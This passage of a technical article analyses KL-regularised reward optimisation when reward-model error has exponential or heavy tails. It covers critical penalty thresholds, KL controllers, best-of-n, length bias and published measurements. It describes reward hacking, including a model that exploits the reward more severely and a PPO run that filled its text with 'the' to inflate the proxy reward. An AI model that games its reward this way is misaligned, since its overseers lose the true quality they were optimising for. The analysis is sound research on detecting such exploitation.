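Differentiating gives dm/dd = m/(m − 1), which is the penalty coefficient β that would produce the same policy. A small increase in divergence raises the average reward by β times that increase. As the budget grows, β falls towards 1/λ but never reaches it.

The table compares the gain over the base policy's average for λ = 1 with the gain for a Gaussian reward that has the same standard deviation of 1.

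| Budget d (nats) | Gaussian gain | Exponential gain | Equivalent β, exponential | Mroueh's bound, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.15 | 1.47 | 2.41 |
| 5 | 3.16 | 7.09 | 1.14 | 8.16 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 12.6 | 1.08 | 14.5 |
| 20 | 6.32 | 23.2 | 1.04 | 26.3 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 104.7 | 1.01 | 114.1 |

With heavy-tailed error, no row would have a highest value. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL budget limits the average reward under light tails.

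Mroueh's bound for the exponential comes from a class called sub-gamma. A reward belongs to it, with variance factor σ² and scale c, if the logarithm of the base policy's average of exp(θ(U − E[U])) is at most θ²σ²/(2(1 − cθ)) for θ between 0 and 1/c. The gain is then at most

√(2σ²·KL) + c·KL.

An exponential reward satisfies the condition with σ = c = 1/λ, so c is the critical value β_c.

Mroueh suggests aiming for a base policy whose reward has sub-gamma tails, because more reward is then available at each KL divergence. This is good advice only if the heavier tail comes from true utility, because if it comes from error, the extra reward is error too.

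For rewards between −B and B, Mroueh bounds the gain by B√(2·KL). This bound can be very loose because it uses only the range of the rewards. Centring the rewards in the first table gives B = 10, so at 7.0 nats the bound is 37, although the rewards span only 20 and the actual gain is 9.

A KL budget also behaves differently when it applies to the average over prompts, as in Mroueh, rather than to each prompt, as in Yang and colleagues. For the earlier pair of equally common prompts with λ = 2 and λ = 0.5, limiting each prompt to 5 nats gives average rewards of 4.0 and 16.2. If only the average is limited to 5 nats, the best policy uses 9.96 of the 10 total nats on the second prompt, raising its average reward to 27, while the first prompt's rises only from 0.50 to 0.65. An averaged budget therefore concentrates optimisation on the prompt with the most error-prone reward, as a shared β does.

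### Adjusting β to reach a KL target

Developers often enforce a KL budget with a controller that adjusts β during training, as Ziegler and colleagues did. The controller raises β when the measured divergence is above the target and lowers β when it is below.

For purely exponential error, the optimal policy's divergence rises continuously from zero to infinity as β falls from infinity to β_c, so each divergence target corresponds to exactly one β, which is above β_c. With λ = 1, a target of 10 nats corresponds to β = 1.08. The developer does not need to know λ. If training lags behind the optimum, the controller may temporarily push β below β_c, but the divergence then keeps growing until it passes the target and the controller raises β.

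This protection depends on the shape of the tail. For the density proportional to x^(−3)·exp(−x), the optimal policy's divergence never exceeds 0.48 nats, so no β corresponds to a target of 5 nats. A controller would lower β below 1, the divergence would grow past the target, and the controller would raise β above 1 again, never reaching a stable value. With a budget d above 0.48, policies can approach an average reward of 1.52 + d, but never reach it, by giving a tiny probability to ever larger rewards.

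If an exponential reward error is truncated at M, the controller can settle at a β below 1/λ. The KL divergence at β = 1/λ is about λM/2 − ln(λM), which is 7.0 nats for λM = 20. If the KL target is higher than this, the controller settles at a smaller β and the policy concentrates near the maximum error.

Kwa and colleagues doubt that a KL target protects true utility when error is heavy-tailed. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward and how severely. Greater severity raises the reward while adding almost no KL divergence, which leaves little reason to improve quality. With exponential error, exploiting the reward with probability p and severity t adds about pλt nats, so greater severity uses up more of the KL target. The best policy improves quality until another nat used on quality would add no more reward than a nat used on error.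 If utility is normally distributed with variance σ², the gain in quality is σ²/β, which approaches the earlier ceiling of σ²λ as the target rises.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n outputs, has no β and therefore no critical value. Its average reward for exponential error is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/λ.

We can see why by sorting the n errors from smallest to largest. The smallest is 1/(nλ) on average. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the average gap to the next error is 1/((n − 1)λ), and so on, up to an average gap of 1/λ between the two largest.

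The KL divergence does not depend on the reward's distribution, provided it is continuous and no two outputs share a reward. The winner's rank among the base policy's outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, has density n·u^(n−1). Its divergence from a uniform rank is

∫ n·u^(n−1)·ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n, over u from 0 to 1.

Mroueh proves that this value is an upper bound in more general settings, including some where different outputs can have the same reward. The table compares best-of-n with the tilted policy at the same KL divergence, for λ = 1.

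| n | KL divergence (nats) | Average reward, best-of-n | Average reward, tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.08 | 2.59 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 3.38 | 4.29 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 4.74 | 5.96 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 7.49 | 9.12 |
| 65,536 | 10.09 | 11.67 | 13.71 |

The tilted policy's higher average reward comes from rare, very large errors. At n = 16, the standard deviation of the reward is 1.26 under best-of-n and 4.29 under the tilted policy. About 0.9% of the tilted policy's outputs have an error above 20, compared with about 3 in 100 million under best-of-16. Drawing more samples moves the distribution to the right but leaves its tail rate at λ, while tilting lowers the rate to λ − θ. A developer worried about extreme errors might therefore accept the lower average reward of best-of-n.

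Yang and colleagues note that in experiments, best-of-n often matches or beats reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence. No policy can beat the tilted policy at the same divergence, so these results suggest that the reinforcement learning runs did not reach their optimum.

They also prove that best-of-n and the tilted policy become equivalent as outputs get longer, if the model draws each token independently and the reward is a sum of bounded token scores. Exponential error does not satisfy these assumptions, and the KL divergence of best-of-n from the matching tilted policy grows from 0.70 nats at n = 16 to 1.89 nats at n = 65,536.

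Mroueh has a similar result for rewards between −M and M, with an explicit error bound for n equal to the exponential of the KL budget. If M = 5 and the matching β is 1, that bound falls below one nat only when n exceeds about 76 billion.

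## Could real reward models have exponential-tailed error, and how would one tell?

Ordinary flaws in a reward model, such as a small bonus for every extra token, could produce an exponential tail. The reward models that researchers have measured look lighter-tailed than an exponential, but the samples were too few, and often too short, to settle the question. Estimates from base-policy samples are also unreliable near the critical KL penalty coefficient, because they stay finite even where no optimal policy exists.

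### A bonus for every token

Suppose the base policy ends its output with the same probability p at every token. An output then exceeds n tokens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is an exponential tail in n. If the reward model adds an undeserved b for each token, the error is b times the length, and

λ = −ln(1 − p)/b, so β_c = b/(−ln(1 − p)).

Each extra token adds b to the reward and −ln(1 − p) nats to the output's surprisal, and β_c = b / (−ln(1 − p)). The tilted policy raises the probability of continuing at each token from 1 − p to (1 − p)·exp(b/β). This probability is below 1 when β > β_c, so every output eventually ends, and it reaches 1 at β = β_c.

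The table uses p = 0.005 and b = 0.01, for which β_c is 1.995.

| β | Chance of stopping at each token | Mean length (tokens) | Average error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.5% | 200 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.40% | 250 | 2.5 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.25% | 400 | 4.0 | 0.30 |
| 2.2 | 0.047% | 2,100 | 21 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 0.0013% | 80,000 | 800 | 390 |

At β = 2.2 the outputs are more than ten times as long as the base policy's, but the KL divergence averages only 0.0034 nats per token, so a developer who monitors the divergence per token might not notice. A limit on output length softens the change in length. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, lengths at β = β_c are spread evenly up to the limit and average about 500.

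Real answers rarely stop after one token, so p, the chance of stopping at each token, is not constant from the start, but only its value at long lengths affects the tail. If p keeps rising with length, the tail is lighter than exponential and length creates no threshold. If p falls towards zero, the tail is heavy. The tail is exponential only if p settles at a positive constant.

A rare fault can change that constant. If one output in a thousand falls into a repetitive loop with a 0.0005 chance of stopping at each token, β_c rises from 2 to 20, even though the average length barely changes.

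### Evidence on length bias

Reward models often favour longer outputs. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) found a strong correlation between score and length in 4,000 outputs. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks. They compared rewards among outputs of similar length to separate the gain due to length from the rest.

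| Task | Correlation of reward with length | Mean length before and after PPO (tokens) | Reward gain | Gain due to longer outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | 0.72 | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Technical questions | 0.55 | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.41 |
| Dialogue | 0.67 | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

These figures give a rough estimate of the threshold β_c. Dividing the last column by the increase in length gives about 0.006, 0.008 and 0.020 of reward per token. If the base policy had a constant chance of stopping at each token, set to match its mean length, β_c would be about 0.6, 1.5 and 1.2. The standard runs used β = 0.04, far below all three.

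However, the outputs did not grow without limit. Some of the runs may have stopped early, and the technical answers were already close to the length limit before training. Tripling β to 0.12 cut the mean length on long-form questions from 230 to 120 tokens, but barely changed it in dialogue, where it was 97 compared with 94.

The reward bonus per token may also shrink as outputs get longer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained reward models on 30,000 human comparisons, then fitted a small network to predict the reward from length alone. The reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly.

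If the bonus stops growing with length, it contributes only a bounded error and creates no threshold. If it keeps growing at a lower slope, that slope sets β_c. With p = 0.005, a bonus of 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and 0.001 per token afterwards gives β_c = 0.2 instead of 2. The lengths that matter here are rare in preference data, so a curve fitted to those data is least reliable there.

Part of the bonus may also be justified. Zhao and colleagues note that people often prefer more detailed answers, which tend to be longer. Even so, one of their reward models picked the preferred answer in 81% of pairs where that answer was longer, but in only 57% of pairs where it was shorter.

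Separating length from quality is hard because evaluators may also be biased toward longer outputs. Singhal and colleagues trained some models with a reward that depended only on how close an output came to a target length. Simulated human judges preferred these models' outputs to the starting model's 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three tasks, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for models trained on the learned reward. An evaluator with the same length bias as the reward model would count much of the reward model's error as true utility.

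### Squares and products of ordinary features

The square of a Gaussian variable has an exponential tail, as shown earlier, and so does a sum of such squares. Suppose the error is a sum of terms kᵢzᵢ², where the zᵢ are independent Gaussian features with standard deviation 1 and the kᵢ are positive. Then

Z(θ) = Π (1 − 2θkᵢ)^(−1/2),

where the product runs over all the features. The factor with the largest k becomes infinite first, so β_c is twice the largest k.

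For example, if fifty features have k = 0.1 and one has k = 0.5, the fifty weak features account for two-thirds of the error variance, but the strong one sets β_c at 1. Without it, β_c would be 0.2.

An error that is the product of two jointly Gaussian features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, also has an exponential tail. In this case β_c = 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the features. Such an error could arise if a confident tone raised the score in proportion to the amount of technical vocabulary. Many neural networks rescale their internal activations to a fixed size, which would limit how large these features can get, so the tail would look exponential only up to that limit.

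### Rewards that compare two models

A developer might reward outputs that a second model q finds more likely than the base policy does:

U(y) = ln( q(y)/π₀(y) ).

Under the base policy, the mean of exp(U) is the sum of q(y) over the outputs that policy can produce, which is at most 1. The probability that U exceeds x is therefore at most exp(−x), so the tail rate is at least 1 and β_c is at most 1. At β = 1 the tilted policy is q itself, provided the base policy can produce every output that q can.

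The bound can be loose. For example, suppose the base policy stops at each token with probability 0.005 and q with probability 0.0025, and the two are otherwise the same. The log-ratio then grows by about 0.0025 per token, and β_c is 0.5.

The implicit reward of a model trained with DPO is the β used in training times the log-ratio of the model's probabilities to the base policy's. If that reward is used to train another policy from the same base, β_c is therefore no larger than the DPO β. This bound is no longer guaranteed if the reward compares two models and neither is the base policy, because the base probabilities don't cancel.

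### What the published measurements show

Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models have heavy tails. The smaller is an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the larger is Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 uniformly random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that Llama 7B-chat had generated. (One sentence in the paper names Llama as a scorer of the random sequences, but the plots are labelled Starling.)

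The main tool was the probability plot, which compares the sorted scores with the values expected from a chosen distribution and gives a straight line if the two match. Pythia's scores on random tokens looked normal. Starling's scores on generated text also looked roughly normal, with a left skew, and their plot against an exponential bent downwards, so the highest scores were lower than an exponential tail would give. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and their exponential plot was consistent with either a light or a heavy tail.

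They also used the Hill estimator, which averages ln(x/t) over all scores x above a threshold t. For a Pareto tail, the estimate settles at one over the tail's exponent as t rises. On generated text it did not settle, so it gave no sign of a heavy tail. On random tokens it was about 0.20 at high scores, which would correspond to a power law with exponent 5.

An exponential tail can give a Hill estimate close to 0.20. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.18 for the top 1% of rewards and 0.13 for the top 0.1%, and it approaches zero slowly as the fraction shrinks. The estimate also changes if we add a constant to every reward, which has no effect on β_c. So we can't tell from an estimate of 0.20 whether the tail is exponential or a power law.

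These tests also could not have revealed an exponential tail caused by length. The random sequences all had the same length, and the generated ones had at most 133 tokens, so a bonus of 0.01 per token could add at most 1.33 to a generated sequence's reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that random tokens are also unlike any base policy a developer would use. They asked only whether the tails were heavy or light, and did not estimate λ.

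Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched directly for high-scoring sequences using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, which repeatedly replaces tokens with others that raise the score. After 1,000 iterations on 133-token sequences, the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own outputs. This is the sequence mentioned earlier. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy and raise the average score by 0.026. With the same divergence, a policy could instead sample only from the top-scoring 1.6 in a million of the base policy's outputs.

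A search like this can show that a tail is heavy, but not that it is light. It finds one output, whereas the tail probability is the total probability of all outputs with similar scores, and there may be a huge number of them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger search might find higher rewards.

### Experiments with artificial error

Kwa and colleagues deliberately added heavy-tailed error in two further experiments. One was the best-of-n test on synthetic data described earlier, which also included Lévy-distributed error. The Lévy distribution's tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite, and utility never rose noticeably above zero with this error.

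The other experiment used PPO to train Pythia 1B, a small language model. A learned reward model stood in for true utility, and the artificial error depended on how often the word "the" appeared. A controller adjusted β to target a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it produced text full of the word, and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. According to the paper, the result depends on the training settings, and clipping the reward would have prevented it.

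This experiment did not use exponential error either. At a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, an exponential error can average at most 2.36/λ, compared with 1/λ under the base policy. A fixed bonus for each "the" would also have been bounded, because responses were limited to 256 tokens.

### How to estimate the tail rate

The simplest method is to draw many outputs for one prompt, plot the logarithm of the share with reward above x against x, and measure the slope at large x. The plot becomes a straight line with slope −λ if the tail is exponential, keeps getting steeper if it is Gaussian, and flattens out if it is Pareto.

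Another method is to choose a threshold t and average U − t over the outputs with reward above t. For an exponential distribution, this average is 1/λ at every threshold, so it estimates β_c directly. With k outputs above the threshold, the relative standard error is about 1/√k.

The table gives the exact average excess for four rewards. The last column is for the earlier mixture, in which one output in a million has an exponential reward with rate 0.5 and the rest have Gaussian rewards.

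| Share of outputs above the threshold | Exponential, λ = 1 | Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Pareto, tail 1/x³ | Gaussian with a rare exponential group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 1.1 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.34 | 2.3 | 0.34 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 0.24 | 10.8 | 0.24 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 0.17 | 232 | 2.0 |

With 10,000 samples, the top 1% contains 100 outputs, so the standard error of their average excess over the cutoff is 10%. The top 0.01% contains a single output. A Gaussian reward would give an average excess of 0.34 ± 0.03 for the top 1% and 0.28 ± 0.09 for the top 0.1%, and an exponential tail with β_c = 0.3 would fit both. The rare group of outputs with an exponential tail would not appear in the sample, although it sets the critical KL penalty.

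Drawing more samples extends the observed tail only slowly. The largest of n exponential rewards is typically about ln(n)/λ, so doubling the range of rewards in the sample requires squaring the number of samples.

Factors in the tail that vary more slowly than the exponential also bias the estimate. The true β_c is 1 for both the gamma distribution with k = 3 and λ = 1 and the density proportional to x^(−3)·exp(−x). For the gamma distribution, the average excess is 1.23 over the top-1% threshold and still 1.14 over the top-0.01% threshold. For the other density, it is about 0.7 over the top-0.01% threshold.

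Because tail rates can differ between prompts, a developer has to make a separate estimate for each one.

### Using trained policies to estimate the threshold

A developer can reach further into the tail by sampling from trained policies, because they produce high rewards more often. For an exactly exponential reward, the standard deviation under the optimal policy is 1/(λ − 1/β). Its reciprocal, λ − 1/β, falls linearly as 1/β rises and reaches zero at 1/β = λ.

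In the length example, the standard deviation of length is almost equal to its mean. One over the mean length is 0.00251 at β = 4 and 0.00047 at β = 2.2. Plotted against 1/β, the line through these two points reaches zero at 1/β = 0.501, which gives β_c = 1.995 without any training at or below the threshold.

This method assumes training has reached the optimum. If training stops short by the same proportion at each β, the estimate of β_c is too low by that proportion. The method also fails if the exponential outputs are rare, since the spread of rewards then looks Gaussian until β is almost at the threshold.

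A developer can estimate the threshold without knowing the true utility, because it depends on the tail of the reward. But none of these methods shows whether the high rewards are errors. To learn whether utility would rise along with reward, someone has to judge the highest-scoring outputs independently.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' method for estimating reward gains from base-policy samples also estimates how a second reward would change when a policy trains on the first. If the second reward is trustworthy, the estimate gives the gain in true utility at each β. With independent exponential error, that gain should level off at the ceiling derived earlier.

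### Why sample estimates hide the threshold

As noted earlier, the sample estimate of Z, the average of exp(U/β) over n outputs, is finite even when Z is infinite. For an exponential reward, the terms in this average have a power-law tail:

P(exp(X/β) > z) = P(X > β ln z) = z^(−β/β_c).

A power law has infinite variance when its exponent is 2 or less, and an infinite mean when its exponent is 1 or less. As β decreases, the variance of the estimate of Z therefore becomes infinite at 2/λ, well before the optimum disappears, and the estimate stops converging at 1/λ.

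| β/β_c | Variance of the terms | Extra samples needed to halve the typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | finite | 4 times as many |
| 1.5 | infinite | 8 times as many |
| 1.1 | infinite | about 2,000 times as many |
| 1 or below | infinite, as is the mean | no number is enough |

Estimating uncertainty from the spread of the sampled terms, as is usual, fails here because the sample variance is always finite, and it is misleadingly small when the sample contains none of the rare, very large terms.

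A better check is how much of the total comes from a few outputs. A developer can measure this by dividing each term by the sum of all the terms to get its share, then adding up the squares of the shares. If no output dominates, the result is close to 1/n. For an exponential reward with β below β_c, it averages about 1 − β/β_c however large n is. At half the critical value it is about 0.5, as if the estimate came from two equal terms. If the result does not fall when the developer draws ten times as many outputs, that is a reason to suspect that Z is infinite.

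Another sign of an exponential tail is how fast the estimated reward rises with the number of samples, n. For an exponential with β well below β_c, the estimate is close to the largest sampled reward, which rises by about 2.3/λ with every tenfold increase in n. For a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the largest reward rises by only 0.6 between 1,000 and 10,000 samples.

### The estimated limits of alignment

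Monteiro Paes and colleagues applied estimators of this kind to real reward models. For a safety task, they sampled from Zephyr-7B and scored the outputs with a reward model trained on human judgements of safety. For a summarisation task, they used Pythia-1B and a reward model of the same size. They estimated the highest reward gain at each KL divergence from 10,000 outputs per prompt, and plotted the results.

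They observed that small samples underestimate the gain and cut off the curve at high KL divergence, and attributed this to the variance of high-reward samples. Their KL estimator also has a hard upper limit. If wᵢ is the share of the total weight on output i, the estimate is

Σ wᵢ ln(n·wᵢ) ≤ ln n.

The limit is 6.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 9.21 for 10,000. On the safety task the curve ended at 9.14 nats, just below the 10,000-sample limit. The end of the curve therefore reflects the number of samples, not how far a policy could go.

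At high KL divergence, the estimated optimal policy puts nearly all its weight on the highest-scoring of the 10,000 outputs, so it is almost the same as best-of-10,000. The largest gains were 2.764 for the estimated optimum and 2.722 for best-of-n, with n up to 10,000. These similar gains are therefore weak evidence that best-of-n is optimal there.

The middle of the curve is more informative about the tail. At 3.2 nats, best-of-64 achieves 93% of the optimal gain for a Gaussian reward but only 75% for an exponential one. Estimating the optimal gain from 10,000 samples gives too low a value, which would hide some of the exponential's shortfall, but roughly half of the shortfall should remain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found best-of-n on or near the estimated optimum at every KL divergence, which suggests that the rewards had lighter tails than an exponential.

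Their convergence results suggest the same. The curves from 1,000 and 10,000 samples nearly overlapped over most of the range. For an exponential reward, the estimated gain at 3 nats would still rise by roughly a tenth between those sample sizes, and the true gain would be even higher.

If the tail were exponential after all, we could estimate the threshold from the safety results. The best of 10,000 exponential rewards exceeds the mean by 8.8/λ on average, so a gain of 2.764 implies β_c = 1/λ = 0.31, about six times the largest coefficient they tried for PPO on this task (0.05). If the reward were Gaussian instead, the same gain would imply a standard deviation of 0.72 and no threshold.

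These results cover only outputs common enough to appear among 10,000 samples, so they cannot rule out a rare group with an exponential tail, like the one in the earlier mixture.
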